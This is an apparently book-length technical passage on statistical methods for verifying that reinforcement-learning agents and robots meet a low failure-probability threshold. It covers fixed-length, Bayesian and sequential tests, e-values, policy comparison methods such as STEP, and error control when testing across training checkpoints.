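A simulator can run faster than real time and on many processors at once. Uesato and colleagues needed 231 days of processor time to run 8 million episodes of their humanoid. At that rate, 3 million episodes would take about 87 processor-days, which is feasible for a single agent. Three billion would take about 237 processor-years. A large company could run that many once, but hardly for every checkpoint it considers.

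Tests in the physical world take far longer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

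If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which they would kill about 96 people. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. At the time of the report, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but the count would have to start again after any software change that might affect safety.

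Verifying the rate of a more common event takes fewer miles. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock conclude that a few million miles of driving can demonstrate acceptable crash and injury rates if the cars perform perfectly, but that driving alone can't establish the death rate before the cars go on sale.

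### The argument from ultra-high reliability

Software engineers reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement was a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for flights of one to ten hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that such a figure is reasonable. If a critical system has a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

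In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to verify the requirement. A system with a failure probability of 10^-9 over ten hours fails on average once in 10^10 hours, which is more than a million years. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

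One way around this is to fit a curve to a program's failure rate as engineers fix its bugs, then use the curve to predict the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement once engineers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

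Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the test had run for 22 times the system's estimated average time between failures, and after 130 failures, 70 times. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. The only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. This problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where a training update can change the agent's behaviour in every state at once. Episodes without failures at one checkpoint are not evidence that the next checkpoint is safe without some further argument.

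Another approach is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could verify the one-in-a-million rate for each version and calculate the system's failure rate from it.

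However, different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. For highly reliable versions, checking independence is as hard as testing the whole system. If simultaneous failures occur once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran the system for 100 years would probably see none. An engineer who trained three policies and let them vote would face the same difficulty, particularly if all three learned in the same simulator.

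Testing to very low probabilities is still feasible in some cases. Butler and Finelli note that if a system acts only once a day, and a test of one action takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aviation figure in about 1.3 years. Simulation can speed up an agent's test episodes in the same way, and importance sampling, covered in a later section, can reduce the number of episodes needed. The argument against such testing is strongest when tests must run in real time on physical machines. For a simulated agent, computing time is a less strict limit, and the simulator's accuracy matters more.

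Safety standards largely reflect this argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What a prior can add

All the bounds so far use only the test results. A developer usually knows more, for example how the agent was trained and how similar agents performed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over p that describes what the developer believes before the test, and use the test results to update it to a *posterior*.

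A posterior describes what an assessor can know from the evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes this from the system's own chance of failing. Unlike a 95% confidence level, a posterior gives the probability that this particular robot is above the threshold.

The usual prior for a failure probability is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, because the update is then simple addition. After k failures in n episodes, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. If a = 1 and b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under this prior, the probability that p exceeds p* after n clean episodes is (1 − p*)^(n+1). The robot therefore needs 2,994 clean episodes, one fewer than before, for a 95% posterior probability of meeting the threshold.

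The number of clean episodes required depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 0.5, is another common choice for someone who claims to know little, and it requires only about 1,920. With a = 1 and b = 1,000, the robot needs 1,995. With a = 1 and b = 2,995, it needs none, because the developer is already 95% sure before testing starts. That last prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 2,994 clean episodes, so anyone who uses it should be able to say what evidence justifies it.

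Under a uniform prior on the failure probability, an agent that has completed n episodes without a failure has a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, of completing another n without one. A robot that has completed 2,995 episodes without a fall would therefore have only about an even chance of completing the next 2,995 without one.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* reduces the need to choose a full prior. The assessor makes a limited claim, such as "with probability θ, the failure probability is at most ε", where ε is below the threshold. The method then reports the least favourable posterior among all priors consistent with that claim.

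After a clean test, that prior is easy to find. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, since among the values the assessor vouches for, that one makes a clean test least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p*, where an unacceptable agent has the best chance of a clean test. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that p is at most p* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n].

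Suppose the developer sets ε at a tenth of the robot's threshold, or 0.0001, and wants a posterior probability of at least 95%. The number of clean episodes depends heavily on θ:

| Prior probability that p ≤ 0.0001 (θ) | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

A developer who can justify a θ of 90% could shorten the test by more than two thirds. One who can justify only 50% saves no episodes compared with the zero-failure rule, because the method's result has to hold for every prior consistent with that weaker claim. A critic can dispute θ without having to argue about the shape of an entire distribution. But θ has to rest on evidence other than the test itself, or the same episodes would be counted twice.

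For thresholds as low as 10^-9, using a prior gives the developer little more than the confidence they started with. Suppose the developer is 50% sure that the agent can never fail (ε = 0), and then runs a million clean episodes. The guaranteed probability that p is at most 10^-9 rises from 50% to 50.025%. To reach 95% after the same test, the developer would have to be 94.995% sure beforehand, and almost all of that confidence would have to come from something other than testing, such as a proof about the agent's behavior.

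## Deciding when to stop testing a frozen agent

The tests in the previous section fix the number of episodes in advance. The one that allows ten failures takes about 16,960 episodes to pass, even if the robot has not fallen once by episode 10,000. The tester can reject the robot at the eleventh fall, since it has then failed the test, but can't accept it early. In a *sequential* test, the tester checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough to accept or reject the robot. This needs its own error calculation, because the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the results did not influence when the test ended.

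### Statistical model checking

Fixed-length and sequential tests can both be part of statistical model checking, which the walking robot's tester would carry out as follows:

1. Write the requirement as a property with a time limit, such as "the torso leaves the permitted range within 1,000 steps". Without a limit, a run in which the robot stays upright would never settle whether the property is true.
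2. Let the policy choose the actions. Only chance then remains, and the Markov decision process becomes a *Markov chain*.
3. Draw a random start and simulate until the robot falls or reaches step 1,000.
4. Check whether the property was true in that run, and record yes or no.
5. Repeat with fresh randomness, then either estimate the probability with an error bound or test whether it is below the threshold.

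The humanoid can be tested even though it has too many states to list, because the simulator only has to keep the current state in memory. The number of runs needed depends on the failure probability and the permitted error, not the number of states.

Simulating whole episodes can also reveal problems that a step-by-step comparison misses. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a frozen grid without stepping into a hole. A neural network trained to copy an expert could be almost perfectly accurate, choosing the expert's action in every state but one. If that one mistake leads into a hole on the usual route, the network will still play badly.

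### Testing a neural driver on Racetrack

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to neural network policies. The test case was Racetrack, in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the network picks one of nine accelerations. The track is slippery, so the acceleration fails 20% of the time and the car keeps its old velocity.

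They started the car at rest from each cell of the map and estimated its crash probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. They then coloured each cell by its estimate to show where the policy was unsafe. On the smallest of three tracks, the network with the highest return had a crash probability below 0.1 from most cells. On the other two tracks, the best networks crashed more than half the time from large parts of the map.

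Gros and colleagues then raised the chance of a failed acceleration to 50% and compared one network with the best possible policy, which they computed by probabilistic model checking. The network came close to the best policy only near the goal line, so the slippery surface did not account for all its failures. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line learned just one of the two ways round, and the map showed that it could not drive on the other side.

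The training curve showed neither problem, since it records only the average return. In one case, another 20,000 training episodes raised the return slightly, but the car's chance of reaching the goal from one area near the start dropped below 25%.

An error of 0.01 is small enough to tell a crash probability of 0.1 from one of 0.5, but too large for the walking robot, whose threshold is a tenth of that error. However, the method can handle large models. When the same group refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed from each cell hardly changed. Testing took longer mainly because each run had more steps.

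The tester does not need to see the network's weights. The program sends the network a state and receives an action, so the same test would work for a hand-written policy. The test does need a simulator. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists this as the method's main requirement, since the original program accepts only environments written as formal models in the JANI language. The PyDSMC tool works with Gymnasium environments instead.

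### How repeated looks raise the error

Extending a failed test gives the robot a second chance to pass, and checking after every episode gives it many more. Suppose a tester accepts the robot as soon as the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.001 or lower. The robot can then pass at episode 2,995 with no falls, about 4,740 with one, about 6,290 with two or about 7,750 with three.

Each of these four tests is valid if the tester commits to it in advance and runs no others. A tester who instead stops at the first one the robot passes will accept a robot whose failure probability is exactly 0.001 about 10.8% of the time, more than twice the intended error level. With no limit on the number of episodes, the robot is certain to pass eventually, because its observed failure rate fluctuates around 0.001 and will at some point fall far enough below it.

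Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, found the same problem when comparing two robot policies. They simulated pairs of policies with equal success rates and repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample test for comparing two rates. This produced false positives more often than the test's nominal error level of 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

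The statistician Abraham Wald developed a solution in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares two specific values of the failure probability. One is the threshold p*, and the other is a lower value, p₁, at which the developer would want the agent to pass. After k failures and m clean episodes, the tester calculates how much more likely those results would be under p₁ than under p*:

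Λ = (p₁/p*)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p*))^m.

The tester also chooses β, the permitted probability of rejecting an agent whose failure probability is p₁. The rule after every episode is then:

- accept the agent if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/δ;
- reject it if Λ ≤ β/(1 − δ);
- otherwise run another episode.

For the walking robot, p* is 0.001. If p₁ is half of that, 0.0005, and both error levels are 5%, the tester accepts the robot when Λ reaches 19 and rejects it when Λ falls to 1/19. Each clean episode multiplies Λ by about 1.0005, and each fall halves it. A robot that never falls therefore passes after 5,885 episodes. Each fall adds about 1,385 clean episodes to the requirement, the number needed to double Λ again.

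| Falls so far | Accept once clean episodes reach | Reject if clean episodes are no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,885 | – |
| 1 | 7,270 | – |
| 5 | 12,810 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 19,740 | 7,970 |

A robot can't fail this test with fewer than five falls. After five falls, the tester rejects the robot only if all five came within roughly the first thousand episodes.

Wald's test rejects far fewer good robots than the zero-failure test. A robot whose failure probability is half the threshold fails the zero-failure test 78% of the time but fails Wald's test only about 4% of the time. At a tenth of the threshold, it fails the zero-failure test 26% of the time and Wald's test almost never. However, these robots need more episodes to pass Wald's test, on average about 17,600 at half the threshold and 6,800 at a tenth, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure test.

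A fairer comparison is with a fixed-length test that has similar error rates at both values. That test would take about 31,400 episodes and allow 22 falls. On average, Wald's test takes a little over half as many episodes for a robot at half the threshold, and about 14,900, fewer than half as many, for a robot at the threshold.

Wald's two limits are slightly inexact because a fall halves Λ and can take it well past the lower limit, so the robot at half the threshold fails the test 4% of the time rather than 5%. The robot at the threshold passes about 5.05% of the time, just over the permitted 5%. A tester who must keep false acceptances at or below 5% can wait until Λ reaches 20, which takes 5,987 episodes if the robot never falls.

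### When the true value lies between the two

If a robot's true failure probability is above 0.001, the chance of a false acceptance is even lower than at 0.001, and the same holds for false rejections when the probability is below 0.0005. Between these two values, accepting the robot is the right decision, but the test does not limit the chance of rejecting it, which rises from 4% at 0.0005 to about 95% at 0.001.

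Tests also last longest in this range. At a failure probability of about 0.00072, the gain from clean episodes and the loss from falls cancel out on average, so Λ drifts up and down until it reaches a limit by chance. Such a robot takes about 27,000 episodes on average and passes about half the time. Some tests last much longer, so the tester should set a maximum in advance and reject any robot whose test is still undecided by then. This can only reduce false acceptances, but it also rejects some good robots.

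The choice of p₁ affects the length of the test. If the developer expects a very safe robot and sets p₁ to 0.0001, a robot with no falls passes after 3,270 episodes. Each fall then adds about 2,560 episodes to the requirement, and the test rejects a robot whose probability of falling is half the threshold more than half the time. A wrong guess about the robot can lengthen the test or cause it to reject a safe robot, but it does not make an unsafe robot more likely to pass.

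### Testing as betting

In Wald's test, the tester decides when the test statistic reaches one of two limits. Statisticians have since generalised the test so that a tester can look at the results at any time, stop for any reason, and continue later. These methods use *e-values*, which are nonnegative numbers that the tester calculates from the data. If the agent is unacceptable, the expected value of an e-value is at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence that the agent is acceptable.

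We can think of the e-value as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each episode that the robot won't fall. The odds would be fair if the robot's failure probability were exactly p*. After the episode, the gambler has

E_new = E_old × [1 + λ(p* − Z)],

where Z is 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it did not, and λ sets the size of the bet. A clean episode earns a small amount and a fall costs a lot. If the robot's true failure probability is p, the money is multiplied on average by 1 + λ(p* − p). This is at most 1 when p is at or above the threshold, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money on an unacceptable robot.

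A gambler may get lucky in an unfavourable game, but *Ville's inequality* limits the probability of ever reaching 1/δ dollars to at most δ, however many bets the gambler makes. The tester can therefore check after every episode and accept the robot as soon as the gambler has $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false acceptance.

The two earlier tests for the walking robot are bets of different sizes. With the largest permitted bet, λ = 1/(1 − p*), a single fall loses all the money, and the money reaches $20 after 2,995 clean episodes, as in the zero-failure test. With λ at about 0.5005, the money always equals Wald's Λ for p₁ = 0.0005, so one fall halves it.

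A tester who isn't sure how good the robot is can split the dollar between the two bets and add up the winnings. A robot with no falls then passes after 3,530 episodes, instead of 2,995 with the large bet alone or 5,987 with the smaller one. If the robot falls once, the tester loses the large bet and needs about 8,760 clean episodes in total to reach $20 with the remaining money, instead of about 7,370 with the smaller bet alone. The tester can also change λ between episodes, but has to choose it before seeing the next result.

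*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies this method while a robot is moving. The controller keeps a safety margin because its model of the robot is imperfect, and a smaller margin lets the robot move more freely. The tester records whether each step's error exceeds a candidate margin. With a permitted risk of 10% per step, an error level of 5% and λ = 0.5, a candidate passes after 62 steps in a row within the margin. The tester checks several margins at once and switches the controller to the smallest that has passed.

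The steps in Trakas and colleagues' test are not independent, because the controller's choices affect what happens next. The method still works, because Ville's inequality only requires each bet to be fair or unfavourable given everything that has happened so far. But a passing result then shows only that the risk was below the limit at some time during the test, so they have to allow for a later increase. A frozen agent in a fixed environment doesn't have this problem, because its failure probability per episode stays the same.

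### An upper bound that stays valid

Testers often want a bound on the failure probability p as well as a yes-or-no answer. They can get one by using the same episodes to run a separate betting game against every possible value of p. After each episode, the values against which the money has not yet reached $20 are still plausible. Statisticians call the resulting series of ranges a *confidence sequence*. With probability at least 95%, every range in the series contains the true value. For a Clopper-Pearson bound, this guarantee holds only at one number of episodes chosen in advance.

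This extra freedom requires more episodes. One common betting strategy gives equal weight beforehand to every value of p between 0 and 1. For a robot that never falls, the upper end of the range then reaches 0.001 only after about 12,400 episodes, four times as many as the zero-failure test needs, because the strategy bets most of the initial dollar on the robot falling often. A strategy that concentrates on small values of p would need far fewer episodes, and the 95% guarantee would hold even if p turned out to be large.

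### Comparing robot policies with STEP

Robotics researchers have recently used sequential tests to decide which of two policies is better. They have a strong reason to limit the number of trials, because someone has to reset the objects by hand after each one. Experiments often stop after 10 to 60 trials per policy.

Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP for this purpose. The tester chooses an error level and a maximum number of trials, then runs both policies one trial at a time and counts their successes. Before testing starts, a program computes which pairs of counts justify stopping after each trial. It divides the permitted error evenly over the possible trials and includes as many pairs as that allows. To check the error, it considers policies with equal success rates, at many rates from 0 to 1.

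In one experiment, two robot arms folded a towel using an early and a late checkpoint from the same training run. Over 50 trials each, the early checkpoint succeeded 56% of the time and the late one 92%. STEP would have identified the late checkpoint as better after 19 trials of each. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it would have needed 23 of each, only four more.

Closer comparisons needed far more trials. A comparison of two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials was still inconclusive after 100 trials each. In a simulated block-stacking task, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of 500 trials. STEP needed 225 trials of each to distinguish them, compared with 329 and 417 for two existing sequential methods. A version of Wald's test needed 135, but it was given both success rates in advance, which a real tester would not have. Across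 the experiments, STEP reduced the number of trials by up to 32% compared with the existing methods.

### Partial credit and rankings

STEP only works with results that are either success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential comparison to any score with fixed limits, such as the share of subtasks completed. Its method, N-SCORE, keeps a betting balance that grows when the new policy outscores the old one and shrinks when it scores lower. The tester declares the new policy better when the balance reaches 1/δ.

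On existing results from five simulated tasks, a fixed-length comparison used 2,000 trials in total. STEP would have needed 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial credit would have needed 598. On five tasks with real robots, the fixed-length comparison used 500 trials, STEP used 376 and N-SCORE used 286. Most of N-SCORE's saving over STEP came from partial credit. When trials were scored only as success or failure, N-SCORE needed slightly more of them than STEP.

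Snyder and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning algorithms by their returns. On a simulated humanoid task, 40 episodes of each were enough to tell PPO from another algorithm, DDPG, far fewer than the thousands in the walking robot's test. But the policy with the higher return may fall more often, as with the fast and cautious walkers described earlier, so a detailed score saves trials only if the developer wants to know its average.

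Comparing several policies is harder, because ten policies make 45 pairs and each comparison could be wrong. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) divides a single error budget for the whole ranking among the pairs. When the method settles one pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided ones. It also chooses which policy to run next, giving more trials to those that are hard to separate.

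The tester can use simulations or an expert's opinion to guess which pairs will be easy. A bad guess makes the ranking slower but doesn't raise the probability of an error. Badithela and colleagues report needing up to 50% fewer trials on physical robots than existing methods with the same guarantee. The tester can stop at any time and keep a partial ranking.

### What changes with a fixed threshold

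STEP, N-SCORE and AnyRank compare policies with each other, so none of them shows that a policy is safe enough. If a robot falls in 5% of episodes under one policy and 10% under another, the first will rank higher in a good comparison, but its failure rate is still 50 times the walking robot's threshold.

Testing a policy against a fixed threshold p* is statistically easier than comparing two policies. Only one failure rate is unknown, and the probability of false acceptance is highest when that rate equals p*, so the tester only has to calculate the error at that value. In a comparison, both rates are unknown, and the tester has to control the error for every pair of rates at which the new policy is no better.

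Testing a policy against a fixed threshold is also less noisy than comparing it with another policy, because the threshold has no sampling error. In a fixed-length comparison with 5% error rates, distinguishing a policy with a failure probability of 0.0005 from one with 0.001 would take about 65,000 episodes of each. Testing the better policy against a threshold of 0.001 takes about 31,400 episodes in total.

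The reductions in the number of trials reported in the robotics papers don't carry over directly to rare failures, because most of the policies in those papers succeed or fail often enough for a few dozen trials to be informative. To be accepted as having a failure probability below 0.001 by any valid test at the 5% level, even a robot that never falls must complete at least 2,995 episodes, whether the tester checks the results once or after every episode.

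## Using the threshold to decide when to stop training

The sequential tests in the previous section let a developer check the results many times while testing one frozen agent, whose failure probability never changes. A developer who tests during training checks a series of different agents and stops at the first one that passes. Each new checkpoint is another chance for an unacceptable agent to pass by luck, so the error level has to apply to the whole training run rather than to each test separately.

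### The stopping rule

The full procedure for the walking robot is:

1. Before training, fix the horizon, the threshold p*, the total error level δ, and the share of it, δᵢ, that the i-th test may use.
2. Train for a set number of updates.
3. Save a checkpoint and freeze it, with the settings it will have in use.
4. Run it on fresh episodes that played no part in training.
5. Compute the upper confidence bound on its failure probability at error level δᵢ.
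6. If the bound is p* or lower, stop and release this checkpoint. Otherwise go back to step 2.
7. If the computing budget runs out first, end without an accepted agent.

The settings in step 3 matter because many agents explore during training by acting partly at random. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated driver that drew its actions from a probability distribution. When they made it take its most likely action instead, its failure probability fell by about half.

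In step 6, the developer has to release the checkpoint that passed, because even a little more training produces a different agent that nobody has tested.

Testing bad checkpoints takes few episodes if the test allows no failures, because it can end at the first fall. A robot that falls in 1 of every 100 episodes will fail the test after 100 episodes on average. Only checkpoints near the threshold or better take many episodes to test.

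The rule also needs a minimum standard of performance, since an agent can be safe by doing nothing. In the PyDSMC experiments, Gros and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a grid without hitting moving obstacles. It had no collisions, but it reached the goal only 49% of the time because it often stood still until the episode ended. A rule based only on collisions could have stopped training at that point. Adding a minimum success rate can't increase false acceptances, because the agent must still pass the collision test.

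### What the usual stopping rules show

Developers often stop training when the mean return reaches a target. In the earlier example of the two walkers, developers with a target of 7,000 points would keep training the cautious one and release the fast one, which falls 40 times as often.

Another common rule is to stop once the agent succeeds in enough of a fixed number of episodes. This rule does measure failures, but it usually uses far too few episodes. An agent that succeeds in 100 out of 100 episodes has an upper bound of about 3% on its failure probability at 95% confidence. That bound is 30 times the walking robot's threshold, and it holds only if the developer runs the test once.

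Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Effective Policy Adoption and Validation*, analyse a rule that sounds stricter, which is to stop after m successes in a row. They recommend it for critical systems such as aircraft. If each trial succeeds with probability s, the average number of trials until the first such run is

(1 − s^m) / ((1 − s) × s^m).

A policy that succeeds only 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of ten successes in its first ten trials. If the trials continue, however, it is certain to get ten in a row eventually, after about 411 trials on average. The same is true of any policy that can succeed at all, though the average number of trials varies, so Kuang and Leung suggest adopting a policy only if the number of trials per required success is small.

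The same would happen to the walking robot if the tester waited for 2,995 episodes in a row without a fall, because each fall would start a new attempt at the same test. A robot exactly at the threshold would pass after about 19,000 episodes on average, and one that falls twice as often would pass after about 200,000.

### Fifty chances to pass

Suppose training gets stuck and produces 50 checkpoints that all have a failure probability of 0.001, or an insignificant amount more. Each one passes a test at the 5% level with probability 0.05. The probability that at least one passes is

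1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Every individual test keeps its promise, and the developer still ends up releasing an agent that isn't below the threshold 92% of the time.

The problem is much smaller if the checkpoints are clearly bad. A robot with a failure probability of 0.002 completes 2,995 episodes without a fall only 0.25% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 50 such checkpoints passes is about 12%, still more than twice the intended 5%.

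The risk in a real run therefore depends mainly on how long the agent stays just above the threshold. Suppose its failure probability falls steadily from 0.002 to 0.001. If the developer tests 20 evenly spaced checkpoints during that fall, there is about a 27% chance that one of them passes too early. With only two checkpoints in that range, the chance is about 3%. Testing more often lets the developer stop sooner once the agent is good enough, but it also creates more chances for an earlier checkpoint to pass while the agent is still above the threshold.

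The developer doesn't know in advance how training will go, so the error level should hold for any sequence of checkpoints. Over the whole run, the probability of ever accepting an agent whose failure probability is above the threshold must be at most δ.

### Dividing the error level among the tests

If the developer knows the maximum number of tests, the simplest correction is to divide δ equally among them. This *Bonferroni correction* works because the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With 50 tests and a total error level of 5%, each test gets 0.1%, and a checkpoint needs 6,905 clean episodes to pass.

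The developer has to divide the total error level by the number of tests planned, even if training stops after three. If the run goes on to 60 tests at 0.1% each, the total rises to 6%.

For a run of unknown length, the developer can give each test a smaller share than the one before. One such schedule gives test i an error level of

δᵢ = 6δ / (π²i²).

The sum of 1/i² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ however many tests there are.

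| Test | Clean episodes, no correction | Clean episodes, δ divided by 50 | Clean episodes, decreasing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,995 | 6,905 | 3,492 |
| 5th | 2,995 | 6,905 | 6,709 |
| 10th | 2,995 | 6,905 | 8,095 |
| 50th | 2,995 | 6,905 | 11,312 |
| 100th | 2,995 | not planned | 12,698 |

The number of episodes depends on the logarithm of the error level, so the 100th test is only about four times as long as an uncorrected one. The decreasing schedule makes the first five tests shorter than equal shares would, and the rest longer. This schedule suits a developer who starts testing only once the agent is probably good enough.

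The correction also makes the test harder for good agents to pass. If a robot's failure probability is a tenth of the threshold, its chance of completing every episode without a fall drops from 74% with 2,995 episodes to 50% with 6,905. At half the threshold, the chance drops from 22% to 3%. But good agents can take the test more than once. A robot that stays at a tenth of the threshold will pass after two tests on average. One that stays at half the threshold for all 50 tests has about an 80% chance of passing at least one, though the developer may have used a lot of computing time on unnecessary training by then.

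A test that allows some falls would find that robot sooner. At the 0.1% level, a test that allows ten falls takes about 24,100 episodes, and a robot whose probability of falling is half the threshold passes it about 34% of the time.

Screening checkpoints before the formal test saves more episodes. The developer can run a few hundred episodes on every checkpoint, discard those that fall, and formally test only the rest. Screening doesn't use up any of the error level, because passing it can't end training and the formal test uses fresh episodes. If screening reduces the number of formal tests from 50 to five, each needs only 4,603 clean episodes.

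### Why earlier checkpoints' episodes don't count

Adding up episodes without a fall from several checkpoints to reach the large number required can lead a developer to release an agent that falls too often. Suppose the developer runs 300 episodes on each of ten consecutive checkpoints, for a total of 3,000, slightly more than the original test requires. If the first nine checkpoints never fall and the tenth has a failure probability of 0.005, there is a 22% chance that the developer sees no falls and releases an agent that falls five times as often as the threshold allows.

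Clean episodes from several agents are evidence about the agents' average failure probability. They are evidence about the last agent only if it is no worse than the average, which is what the developer wants to find out. Trakas and colleagues had a similar problem with their changing controller, and had to assume a bound on how much its risk could increase after the test.

A bound of this kind exists for training updates, but it is weak. Suppose that in every state, the old and new policies, given the same random draws, choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. Their episodes are identical until the first different action, so over H steps their failure probabilities differ by at most Hε. To guarantee that an update raises the walking robot's failure probability by no more than 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be 10^-7 or less. Ordinary training updates change the policy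 much more than that. If the policy always picks one exact set of torques, even a tiny change makes the actions different, and the bound is useless.

Data from earlier checkpoints can still help to guide training, as in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021). The paper's training algorithm, SNES, makes 20 slightly altered copies of the current policy, runs one episode with each, and moves the policy towards the copies that did well. It also counts the episodes that met the safety limit, across all the policies so far, and turns the count into a confidence level. When the confidence is below the required 98%, the algorithm works only on reducing violations. Above 98%, it gradually gives more weight to reward.

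This running confidence can be badly out of date. Suppose at least 85% of episodes must be safe. If 90% of the first 50,000 episodes are safe, and the policy then changes so that only half are safe, the running confidence stays above 98% for more than 6,000 further episodes. For their final evidence, Belzner and Wirsing instead freeze the policy every 1,000 episodes and test it separately.

### Training on the test's failures

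A failed test shows the developer where the robot falls, and it would be wasteful not to train on those cases. But once the robot has trained on them, they can't be part of its next test.

Suppose the robot always falls from one starting position in 500 and never falls from the others. In a test with 6,905 random starts, it falls about 14 times. The developer trains it on those 14 starts until it no longer falls from them, then repeats the test with the same 6,905 starts. The robot now passes without a fall, but if it has only memorised those cases, its failure probability on new starts is still about 0.002, twice the threshold.

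To find failures quickly, Uesato and colleagues reran five trained humanoid agents from the starting positions that had caused falls during training. One of the five no longer fell from any of those positions, but it still fell from others.

Even a pass or fail result gives the developer some information about the test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this for medical software, where the US Food and Drug Administration has been considering how to let developers update machine-learning products. Good test data are scarce in medicine, so a developer may want to test many versions on data from the same patients.

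In their setting, the developer learns only whether each version passed, but can use that result to design the next one. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one for each result of the first test), and four possible third versions. Over T tests, the possible versions form a tree with 2^T − 1 members. The simple correction divides the error level among all of them, including the ones the developer never built.

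Feng and colleagues show that this is stricter than necessary. When a version passes, their method transfers that version's share of the error level to later tests. It also considers that successive versions tend to make similar mistakes, so their results on the same patients are not fully independent chances to pass.

The correction is much simpler when training stops at the first pass. The developer continues only after a failure, so there is only one possible second version, one possible third version, and so on. Fifty tests therefore involve 50 possible checkpoints, so dividing δ by 50 is enough even if the tester reuses the same 6,905 starts for every test.

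This only works if the developer learns nothing except that the checkpoint failed. The number of falls, a video of one, or the running time of a test that ends at the first fall would reveal more. In a simulator, developers have little reason to risk reusing starts, because each new checkpoint has to run every episode again anyway and fresh random starts are easy to generate. Reuse makes more sense when starts are expensive to collect, as with traffic situations recorded on real roads.

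### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians would say these corrections are unnecessary. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed results. The tester's decision to stop depends only on results already seen, so it adds a factor that is the same for every value of p and cancels out. After 2,995 episodes without a failure, the posterior for a checkpoint is the same whether the developer planned to run that many or would have kept testing until the robot passed.

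The argument is correct, but it puts all the weight on the prior. Suppose that checkpoints come in only two types, good ones with a failure probability of 0.0001 and bad ones with 0.002, and that each checkpoint's type is independent of the others. The probability that a checkpoint is bad after 2,995 clean episodes is then:

| Share of checkpoints that are good | Probability that a passing checkpoint is bad |
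|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 77% |

These figures hold for the first checkpoint that passes, no matter how many were tested before it. A developer who knows that 10% of checkpoints are good can stop training at the first one that passes and be wrong 3% of the time.

But checkpoints from the same run are not independent. At the other extreme, suppose a run is either good throughout or bad throughout, and 10% of runs are good. If a run fails five tests and passes the sixth, the probability that it is good is about 4%, because a good agent would rarely fail five times. A developer who started again from the 10% prior at the sixth test would calculate 97%. That estimate is biased because it leaves out the five failures, not because the developer stopped training after a pass.

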